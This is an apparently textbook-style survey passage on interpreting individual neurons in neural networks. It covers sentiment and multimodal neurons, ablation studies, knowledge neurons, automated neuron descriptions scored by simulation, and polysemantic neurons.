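In 2015, researchers who inspected neurons in language models by hand found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, reported a more abstract example. They trained a recurrent network, an older kind of language model that reads text step by step and carries a memory forward, only to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 memory units separated positive from negative reviews.

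In a language model studied by Radford and colleagues, a threshold on one unit correctly classified 92.30% of film reviews as positive or negative, while a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. They concluded that the unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. When they fixed the unit at 1 while the model wrote new reviews, the reviews came out positive, and when they fixed it at −1, the reviews came out negative, though sometimes with positive sentences mixed in. Unlike the classification result, this is evidence that the unit influences what the model writes.

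The conclusion that the unit held almost all of the information did not survive a closer test. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained sentiment classifiers on all the units, on the sentiment unit alone, and on all the units except that one. Accuracy on two of their datasets was as follows:

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | IMDB film reviews |
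|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 91.46% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 91.77% |

Deleting the sentiment unit made almost no difference. On the first dataset, 100 randomly selected units usually did better than the sentiment unit alone. The sentiment unit's good performance had shown only that it was sufficient for the task, but Radford and colleagues had treated it as evidence that the other units contained little information.

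Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after each deletion, so it could learn to use whatever remained. Their result shows where the information is, but not which units the language model uses to predict text. Neither study switched off the unit while the model was generating text, which would have tested this more directly.

They also found that a classifier using the network's final state relied heavily on the end of a text. Adding the word "Wonderful" to every test sentence reduced its accuracy on the first dataset from 91.8% to 52.2%, close to chance. This result concerns the whole state, not just the sentiment unit, but it fits Radford and colleagues' observation that the unit follows the sentiment of the passage the model is currently processing.

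### Spider-Man in a picture, a drawing or a word

The closest artificial counterpart to the Halle Berry cell came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the part of the model that processes images. One neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic drawings of him, and pictures of the written word "spider". Others respond to regions of the world, emotions, holidays or brands. In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, the researchers judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64 to 88%) and 18% polysemantic, and could not interpret the remaining 6%.

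Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images that activated a neuron for Donald Trump to different degrees. Of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to Trump. Images that activated it less strongly included colleagues such as Mike Pence, and those with the most negative activations included rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. Goh and colleagues compare such neurons to topics, which cover a subject and whatever people associate with it. The label "Donald Trump" therefore fits the neuron's strongest activations well but its moderate ones less well.

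CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it can recognise, and instead represents each of them with several related neurons. OpenAI reports in its summary of the work that CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, but that the researchers found no San Francisco neuron, nor any simple combination of units such as "California" and "city". Listing what individual neurons respond to can therefore miss a concept that the model distinguishes.

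The readable neurons helped the researchers predict a weakness in CLIP. A finance neuron responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$", so they wrote those characters on a picture of a dog, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. Paper labels also caused misclassifications. This kind of test is informative because researchers use what they know about a neuron to predict a new mistake. But it is less specific than an ablation because writing on a picture changes the activations of many neurons at once.

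### Text patterns and the words they promote

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that MLP neurons in language models work like a memory. In their account, a neuron's input weights are a key that detects a pattern in the text so far, and its output vector is a value that raises the scores of words likely to come next. They tested this on a 16-layer transformer with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia articles.

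For the keys, graduate students read the 25 pieces of text that most activated each of 160 neurons, 10 drawn at random from every layer. They had to describe any pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered between 65% and 80% of the texts. In the lower nine layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as ending in the word "substitutes". In higher layers, they more often concerned meaning, such as being about television programmes.

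This is good evidence that the strongest activations are not random, but weaker evidence that each neuron represents one concept. An average of 3.6 patterns could reflect several aspects of one concept or several unrelated concepts. The study also did not compare the neurons with random directions or untrained networks, and people asked to find repetition in 25 texts may well find some.

Geva and colleagues tested whether each neuron's value matched its key by comparing the word that its output vector promoted most with the word that followed its top-activating text. The two almost never agreed in the first ten layers, and they agreed for up to 3.5% of neurons in the upper layers. A random guess from the model's vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens would be right 0.0004% of the time. For example, one neuron in layer 15 promotes "each" most, and "each" was the next word in 68% of the 50 texts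 that activated it most. The comparison may fail in the lower layers because the vectors there are not yet in a form that the model's final step can convert into words.

Most predictions also come from many neurons together. A typical piece of text activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the word that the layer promoted most was not the top word for any of its neurons, so reading each neuron's top word would not have been enough to identify the layer's.

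### Neurons that appear in every training run

If the same neuron appears each time someone trains a model from scratch, it is less likely to be an accident of one run. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such neurons in five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point. Using 100 million tokens, they correlated every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other four. To allow for chance matches, they subtracted the best correlation with randomly rotated axes:

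excess correlation of neuron i = mean over models m of [max over neurons j of corr(i, j) − max over rotated axes j′ of corr(i, j′)]

Here j and j′ run over the neurons and rotated axes of model m. In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues call these neurons universal and found that they usually had a clear interpretation. Some respond to one word, some to whether the previous token contained a comma, and some to medical text or to places in Canada. Eighteen of the 26 letters of the alphabet had a universal neuron that responded to that letter and, more weakly, to words beginning with it.

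Gurnee and colleagues took the low percentages as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a model does. But the percentages measure how many neurons recur across training runs, and a neuron could be readable without recurring. One run might produce a neuron for Canada, while another splits the same texts between a neuron for Canadian cities and one for ice hockey.

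The study also added to Geva and colleagues' account of output vectors. From about the middle of the network, more and more neurons promote a coherent set of tokens, such as years. In the last layers, many more neurons suppress such a set instead. These suppression neurons are most active when a token from the set actually comes next. The researchers think these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but not certain, and correct the model's confidence.

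One kind of universal neuron can change how certain the model's predictions are, with almost no effect on which token is most likely. It adds a large vector in a direction that contributes almost nothing to the token scores. The final normalisation then divides the whole residual stream by a larger number, which shrinks all the scores. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, for instance, the first has a probability of 88%. Halving both scores lowers that to 73%, but the first token is still more likely. When the researchers forced one of these neurons to larger values, the model's predictions became less certain and the order of the tokens hardly changed. They called it an entropy neuron, after the standard measure of uncertainty. They also pointed out that forcing an activation shows what the neuron can do, not necessarily what it normally does. In some cases a higher activation had the opposite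 effect.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether universal neurons matter more than others. Ablating all of them changed the model's predictions substantially, and much more than ablating non-universal neurons did. In five copies of the small GPT-2, the proportion of universal neurons grew from 4.7% to 5.7% between a quarter and three quarters of the way through training, and more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint still were at the next.

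That comparison is hard to interpret. The paper describes the second group as all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 95% of the total, but it seems implausible that a model could lose that many with hardly any effect. If the group was smaller, its size matters a great deal. Universal neurons in the first layer also had a much larger effect than those in other layers, so the result may have more to do with the first layer than with universality.

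### Are selective neurons more important?

The strongest early challenge to the study of selective neurons came from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. They measured how selective each unit of an image classifier was and how much accuracy fell when they removed it. Their selectivity index was

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

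where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class of images and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8, and a unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0. Morcos and colleagues found little or no relationship between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it. A cat neuron was no more important than a neuron with no obvious meaning, and they warned researchers against concentrating on easily readable units.

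Overall accuracy, however, is a poor measure of a specialised unit's importance. In a standard image classifier with 1,000 classes, if removing a unit lowered accuracy on one class by 50 percentage points and left the others unchanged, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.05 points. Removing an unselective unit that slightly affected every class could easily lower overall accuracy more.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore measured the damage class by class. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much overall accuracy fell when the unit was removed. But removing a single unit often caused a significant loss of accuracy on particular classes, and selectivity predicted that loss well. The two groups had similar data on overall accuracy and disagreed because they meant different things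 by "important".

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, measured how far this went. They ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier by how much the removal of each one hurt the recognition of a given scene. For ski resorts, they tested recognition on a balanced set of images, where guessing gives 50%:

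| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 units most important for recognising ski resorts left the network close to chance at that task, while its accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Keeping only those 20 preserved most of its ability to recognise ski resorts. The researchers also switched off units that matched trees in a network that generates pictures. Trees disappeared from scenes with churches, and the network filled in the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden.

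Averaging over many images can hide a neuron's role, just as averaging over classes can. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2025), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, found that neither a CLIP neuron's direct effect on the output nor its total effect revealed its function. They then isolated the effect that passes through later attention heads. For each neuron, this effect was significant on less than 2% of images, so an average over all images would mostly reflect images where it was not significant.

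### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used interventions to look for neurons that store individual facts. They gave BERT sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the right answer. If a neuron's normal activation is a, and P(z) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has activation z, its contribution is

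contribution = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

This amounts to raising the neuron's activation gradually from zero to its normal value and adding up the resulting changes in probability. The researchers kept neurons that scored highly across many phrasings of the same fact, which removed those that responded to a particular wording. This left about four neurons per fact.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The same changes to neurons chosen for their high activation changed it by less than 2%. The selected neurons therefore affect the model's answers to these questions, but this doesn't show that they store the facts. A reduction of 29% can also leave the answer unchanged. For instance, a probability of 80% would fall to about 57%, and no other word could have more than about 43%.

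Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. They found a small number of neurons that influence whether the model chooses "this" or "these" before a noun, much as knowledge neurons influence its answers about facts. The interventions shifted the probabilities but were usually too weak to reverse the model's choice. If the method also finds neurons for grammatical agreement, its success with facts is not evidence that the model has a special store for them.

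The researchers also examined a related method that edits facts by changing MLP weights. An edit that changed what the model knew should have carried over when they reversed a relation or replaced a word with a synonym, but often it did not. They concluded that MLP weights store patterns in text, which influence how the model expresses facts but do not amount to knowledge. The causal effects that Dai and colleagues measured still stand, but this criticism removes much of the reason for calling the neurons "knowledge neurons".

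### When other neurons back each other up

Removing a neuron that contributes to a behaviour can change nothing, as in the earlier example of two units that copy the same input. Something similar can happen even if no neuron is an exact copy of another. Suppose six neurons each add 1 to the score of the right next word, and only one other word is a serious candidate. If these neurons alone determine the gap between the two scores, the probability of the right word is 1 / (1 + e^−gap).

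| Neurons removed | Gap | Probability of the right word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 95.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 6 | 0 | 50.0% |

Removing any one of the six neurons lowers the probability by about 0.4 percentage points. The six separate effects add up to 2.5 points, but removing all six together lowers it by almost 50 points.

Real models have a lot of this kind of overlap. In the medium-sized GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found 105 universal neurons that responded to the marker at the start of a text. Very few of the apparent duplicates had nearly identical weights. The researchers' two main explanations are that the neurons may share their most common trigger but differ on rarer ones, or that each may estimate the same thing imperfectly, so that their average is more accurate.

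Later layers can also compensate for a neuron's removal. If removing the neuron lowers a word's score, a suppression neuron that normally lowers that word's score may become less active, which restores some of the score. The measured effect is then smaller than the removed neuron's original contribution.

Group ablation can reveal what single ablations miss. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions, and tested each group in three ways. They measured the difference between the model's normal prediction P and its prediction Q after an ablation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical:

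D(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) × log[P(token) / Q(token)]

- They ablated the group. A divergence of at least 0.7 meant that the model needed it for the prediction.
- They kept the group and ablated the other MLP neurons in the same layers, except for a few that influence a large share of all predictions. A divergence of at most 0.2 meant that the group was sufficient within those layers.
- They ablated the group together with the others. If this had little effect, the layers were not important for the prediction, and passing the second test would mean nothing.

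One group of seven neurons helps the model copy a name from earlier in a text. After a passage about a malicious file called Delta.exe, the model normally repeats "Delta", but without the seven neurons it continues with "location". Another group of six makes the model choose words that begin with a vowel after "an". Removing one has almost no effect, but removing several has a large effect. Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged, so the number of neurons removed does not explain the result.

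Such tests establish the role of the group, but finding what each neuron contributes takes more work. Researchers have begun to do both for addition. Shilov and colleagues found a group of eight neurons that is necessary and sufficient, within two layers, on a range of addition prompts. For example, the model normally continues "43 active cases (40 at the border and" with "three", but without the group, "four" is more likely than "three".

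In the same model, Feucht and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that add numbers in base 10. The model uses these neurons both for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find them, the researchers first looked for directions that causally affected the answers to arithmetic problems, then selected neurons whose output vectors lined up with those directions.

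The 28 neurons fall into groups that represent numbers as waves with different periods. A wave with period 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27, so it can indicate the last digit of a number but not its size. A wave with period 2 distinguishes only even from odd. To identify a sum, the model has to combine waves with different periods. A label such as "active when the sum ends in 7" could therefore be correct for one neuron but explain only part of how the model adds.

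Shilov and colleagues checked their method against this result by ranking neurons by their estimated influence on the model's answers to arithmetic prompts. Depending on the task, the top 40 included 61% to 93% of the neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found. The two methods start from different evidence, so this agreement makes it less likely that the addition neurons are an artefact of either method.

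## Can a language model describe neurons reliably?

Most labels described so far came from people who read the texts or looked at the images that activated a neuron. Labeling a whole model this way takes too long. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, had an expert describe 100 neurons by hand, at about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that pace, one person would need more than 18,000 hours for the 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

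In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write a short description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller OpenAI model. They scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Much of the later work on automatic descriptions builds on this method.

### Explain, simulate, score

The method has three steps:

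1. The researchers run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 short texts. They give GPT-4 some of the texts that activate the neuron most, with the activation listed beside each token, and GPT-4 writes a description such as "names of cities".
2. In a separate run, GPT-4 acts as a simulator. It receives the description and some other texts, but not the real activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
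3. The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations over all tokens. This correlation is the description's score.

GPT-4 assigns a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10. The prediction is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities, so it need not be a whole number.

Suppose a neuron has the activations in the first row below, and the simulator takes each of three candidate descriptions literally:

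| | We | flew | to | Paris | in | June | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 | |
| "names of cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| "words about travel" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| "months" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.23 |

The description "names of cities" scores well although it misses the activation on "June". Since correlation ignores scale, predicting 5 for "Paris" instead of 10 would give the same score.

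Bills and colleagues also defined a more expensive score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out in their notes on the method. The researchers replace the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measure how much GPT-2 XL's predictions change:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

Bills and colleagues measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over tokens. The score is 1 if the simulated activations are a perfect substitute for the real ones and 0 if they are no better than a constant. They found that correlation was a reasonable proxy for this score and mostly used it instead. They also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions, in case the descriptions encoded information that GPT-4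 could use but people couldn't read.

### Top texts and random texts

The score depends heavily on the texts used to test the description. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains that Bills and colleagues used either five random excerpts or a mix of five top-activating and five random ones. Random excerpts are more representative, but many neurons rarely fire on them. If a neuron fires on one token in 5,000, there is only about a 6% chance that it fires anywhere in five random excerpts of 64 tokens, and if it doesn't fire, there is almost nothing to predict. Adding top-activating excerpts solved this problem and raised the scores, but those scores mostly reflect the neuron's strongest activations.

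Because of the mixture, a simulator can also score fairly well without identifying which tokens activate the neuron. Suppose the neuron fires equally strongly on 10 of the 64 tokens in each top excerpt and on none in the random ones. A simulator that predicted 10 for every token in the top excerpts and 0 for those in the random ones would score 0.29. A description that gave only the topic of the top excerpts could be enough to reach that score.

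*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) used 400 neurons from OpenAI's data to compare GPT-4's predictions of neuron activations with predictors that give every token in an excerpt the same value. The best of these predictors scored higher than GPT-4. It isn't a usable alternative, because choosing its values requires the real activations. But its higher score means we can't tell from the score alone whether GPT-4 correctly predicted which tokens activated the neuron.

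### Most descriptions scored poorly

The average score for GPT-2 XL was 0.151. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8. The summary adds that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Cammarata, who started the project, wrote in 2026 that about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable by the team's most generous measure. Scores were lower in deeper layers and fell sharply when the researchers applied the method to larger models.

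The low average score was partly due to GPT-4's limits in describing neurons. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, and larger explainer models did better than smaller ones. Scores also rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions after seeing how the neuron responded to them. The low average therefore doesn't show that only a tiny share of GPT-2 XL's neurons are readable.

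### Testing the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the highest-scoring descriptions, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large collection of text for passages where the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each passage fitted the description.

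On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the phrases that matched its description, and only 50% of the passages that made it fire matched the description. One neuron that GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired neurons with descriptions of other neurons. So the descriptions were informative, but much less accurate than one would expect from scores above 0.8.

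Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so their test included many weak activations. With a higher threshold, a larger share of the firings might have matched the descriptions, but the neurons would have fired on fewer of the phrases that GPT-3.5 listed.

Huang and colleagues use a hypothetical neuron to explain how a poor description can get a high score. The neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". A text containing "2001" would expose the mistake, but the top-activating excerpts are selected for containing "2000", so the test depends mainly on the five random excerpts. If 1% of all texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of those five does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. In the other 95% of cases, the wrong description can get a perfect score.

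The researchers then tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that the model uses. Given "The year after 2023 is", a language model should answer 2024. If a group of neurons carries the year, copying their activations from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers made such swaps in tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, and chose the neurons in three ways:

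- at random
- by the score of a description that mentioned the relevant concept
- by how closely the neuron's activations tracked the relevant words

On most tasks, neurons chosen by description had about as much effect as random ones, and they did better only on numbers. Neurons chosen by their activations did much better than both, so some neurons did matter for the tasks, and the descriptions were a poor guide to them. But Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way, so they doubt that single neurons are the right unit for explaining what a model does.

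Huang and colleagues also criticise the wording of the descriptions. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", where the related items could be all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. Another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. The simulator has to interpret such wording, so a score partly depends on whether its interpretation matches the explainer's. They suggest writing explanations in something more precise, such as a programming language.

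### Better descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, improved the method and applied it to all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of the Llama model discussed earlier. Because these neurons are gated, the team described their positive and negative activations separately. The whole project cost about $0.046 per neuron.

They generated 25 descriptions for each pole and kept the one with the highest score. The explainer was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that they had fine-tuned on the best descriptions of 2,000 neurons. It read texts with brackets around the tokens that most activated the neuron, which worked better than listing an activation beside every token. To make so much scoring practical, they also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to act as the simulator.

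Generating several descriptions helps because their quality varies widely. Choi and colleagues show five of the explainer's descriptions for one neuron in the last layer. One, "word fragments" followed by examples such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86, while the other four scored between 0.01 and 0.28. Someone who saw only one of those four might have concluded that the neuron was unreadable.

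The automatic descriptions scored higher than the expert's on the 100 neurons described by both. Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger model that they had prompted, rather than trained, to simulate neurons:

| Simulator | Automatic descriptions | Expert's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 8-billion-parameter model | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Prompted 70-billion-parameter model | 0.38 | 0.34 |

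The expert wrote only about three descriptions per neuron, while the explainer generated 25, so the comparison partly reflects the number of attempts. The expert could also check scores while revising, so both sets of descriptions were tailored to score well with the simulator.

Both simulators used the same descriptions, so the change of simulator caused the entire fall in score from 0.61 to 0.38. A trained simulator is probably better at the task, but Choi and colleagues warn that it may also learn links between wording and activations that make no sense to people. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows which simulator produced it.

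For the same reason, the rise from 0.151 to 0.61 doesn't mean that descriptions became four times better. The two projects studied different models and used different texts and simulators. Choi and colleagues chose descriptions using 20 top-activating excerpts and only five random ones. In their set-up, descriptions scored above 0.151 even with the older prompt format.

The new descriptions also give little information about weaker activations. Choi and colleagues found neurons labelled as biblical that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible. They also noticed that the neurons that most influenced a particular answer often had activations below the range the descriptions covered.

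### Several descriptions for one neuron

A single description may fail because the neuron responds to several things. If a neuron has k unrelated meanings, each rare and all equally frequent and strong, a perfect description of one of them has a correlation of about 1/√k with the neuron's activations on ordinary text. The correlation is 0.71 for two meanings and 0.45 for five, and it takes about 44 meanings to bring it down to 0.15. Real neurons don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the estimate suggests that a few extra meanings are unlikely to explain the very low scores in GPT-2 XL on their own, and that bad descriptions or a weak simulator probably contribute.

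Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, give each neuron five descriptions. They take 1,000 texts from the top 1% of the neuron's activations, sort them into five clusters by similarity, and have a language model describe each cluster. To test a description, they generate texts that fit it and calculate the neuron's AUC, with ordinary texts as the negative examples. The results for GPT-2 XL were:

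| Descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The single descriptions by Bills and colleagues scored 0.64 on the same test, almost the same as the average of 0.65 across the five descriptions. The average is a fairer comparison than the best-of-five score of 0.85, which benefits from having five chances. With the same number of chances, even descriptions taken from other neurons reached 0.65. Five descriptions can, however, record responses that a single description leaves out.

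Kopf and colleagues measure how polysemantic a neuron is by how similar its five descriptions are. One neuron that OpenAI had labelled "possibly monosemantic" received descriptions about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. But the method always produces five clusters and groups texts by their overall content, so a neuron that responds to numbers in recipes, contracts and sports reports could end up with three different descriptions of the same thing.

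*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of meanings vary. A language model writes broad descriptions of the neuron and splits them into separate conditions. A clustering program then groups similar conditions and selects one from each group. The model revises each selected description up to five times. In each round, it uses the earlier versions and their scores to write eight new candidates, and the program keeps the best.

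They applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of several layers of three models. Neurons averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings each in Llama 3.1 8B, and between 2.2 and 2.5 in the smaller open models Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Revision raised the scores by about 0.05 to 0.10. In layer 10 of Llama, for instance, the average score rose from 0.33 to 0.39.

This gain comes from revising the descriptions, since the version without revision had the same number of meanings. Liu and colleagues compare their results with Choi and colleagues' method only through examples, so they do not show how much splitting a neuron's meanings helps. The examples also suggest that NeuronScope can count too many meanings. Choi and colleagues' method described one Llama neuron as responding to the names of particular US cities, such as Corvallis and Rolla. NeuronScope gave it three meanings: the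 word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any town in the world. These meanings overlap, so they are better evidence of uncertainty about how broad the concept is than of three unrelated meanings.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024) describe neurons in image networks with a weighted sum of concepts, such as w₁ × dog + w₂ × pet. Each weight expresses how strongly its concept activates the neuron, so the description can also cover moderate activations. Moderate activations matter because they found that a neuron's effect on the output was spread quite evenly across inputs, rather than concentrated on those that activate it most.

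### When the unit or the viewpoint is wrong

A low score could also mean that the network's concepts lie along directions that no single neuron matches. Bills and colleagues looked for such directions in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL. They started from a random direction, then repeatedly had GPT-4 describe it and adjusted it to better fit the simulator's predictions. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

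This shows that GPT-4 could describe some directions in the layer well, even though it did badly on most of the layer's neurons. The comparison between directions and neurons isn't fair, because the search adjusted the directions to raise their scores but left the neurons unchanged. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much of the increase in scores comes from the search.

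Simulation scores also measure only how well a description predicts when a neuron activates, not how the neuron affects the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter or help the model count sentences. The description "full stops" could get a perfect score in either case.

Conversely, a neuron can look incoherent because the texts that activate it share only what comes next. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, the next word was "boat". An automatic tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. For learned features, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that a score based on the effects of changing a feature accounts for some features that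 other scoring methods miss.

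## What do polysemantic neurons look like, and how common are they?

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reported that unit 55 in one of the model's later layers responds to cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues wrote that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

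The usual example from language models comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which studied a much smaller network, a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server). A human rater found most of the model's neurons hard to interpret, so this one was not an isolated case.

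*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) explains that researchers usually find polysemantic neurons by reading the top-activating examples and noticing that they fall into several groups. It shows an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and a GPT-2 medium neuron that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts two cases from the image classifier ResNet50. One neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, and the other to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Clock faces and combination locks are both dials with marks around the edge, so the second neuron may have two meanings rather than three.

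### Could the inputs share a hidden property?

A neuron that responds to both cats and cars may not be responding to a property they share, even a subtle one. If it were responding to sleekness, for example, it should also respond to other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. According to AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on AI safety, researchers have tested similar neurons this way and found that they activate only on cats and cars.

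Images optimised to activate the neuron provide further evidence. If it detected one shared property, the images should show that property. Olah and colleagues report that they show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts instead. Ordinary optimisation tends to find only one kind of input, so *Feature Visualization* optimised several images together and penalised them for resembling one another:

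maximise Σ a(xᵢ) − λ × Σ similarity(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here a(xᵢ) is the neuron's activation on image i, the second sum runs over pairs of images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty can also introduce details unrelated to the neuron, such as stray eyes.

The shared property could still be one that nobody expects. Some InceptionV1 neurons seemed mysterious until Olah and colleagues worked out what they detect. One family responds to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. In 2026, Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, returned to the early examples of polysemantic neurons and interpreted some of them differently.

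### Why mixed neurons make circuits hard to read

Olah and colleagues wanted to explain networks through circuits, small sets of neurons and the weights that connect them. In InceptionV1, they could often read the weights directly. For example, a neuron that detects curves at a particular angle has positive weights from simpler curve detectors, arranged along the shape of the curve. They understood this circuit well enough to set its weights by hand and get units that behaved much like the originals.

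A weight is easy to read only if the neurons at both ends each have one meaning. Suppose neuron A responds to cats and cars, neuron B in the next layer responds to pets and garages, and the weight from A to B is 0.8. The network may have learned that cats are evidence of pets, that cars are evidence of garages, or both. The same weight also makes cats count as evidence of garages and cars as evidence of pets, which may be only a side effect. If each neuron has five meanings, the weight covers 5 × 5 = 25 possible relations, and Olah and colleagues point out that one can't consider them individually. A path through three such neurons covers 125 combinations of meanings.

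A network can often resolve the ambiguity of a polysemantic neuron by combining it with others. Black and colleagues imagine one neuron that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Suppose each adds 1 to the input of a later car neuron with a bias of −1.5. Either one alone gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, but both together give 0.5, so the car neuron fires. It could also fire by mistake on a picture of a cat beside a dog. Neither weight makes sense without the other, so someone reading the circuit would have to find all the neurons involved in resolving the ambiguity.

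### A different pattern in every dataset

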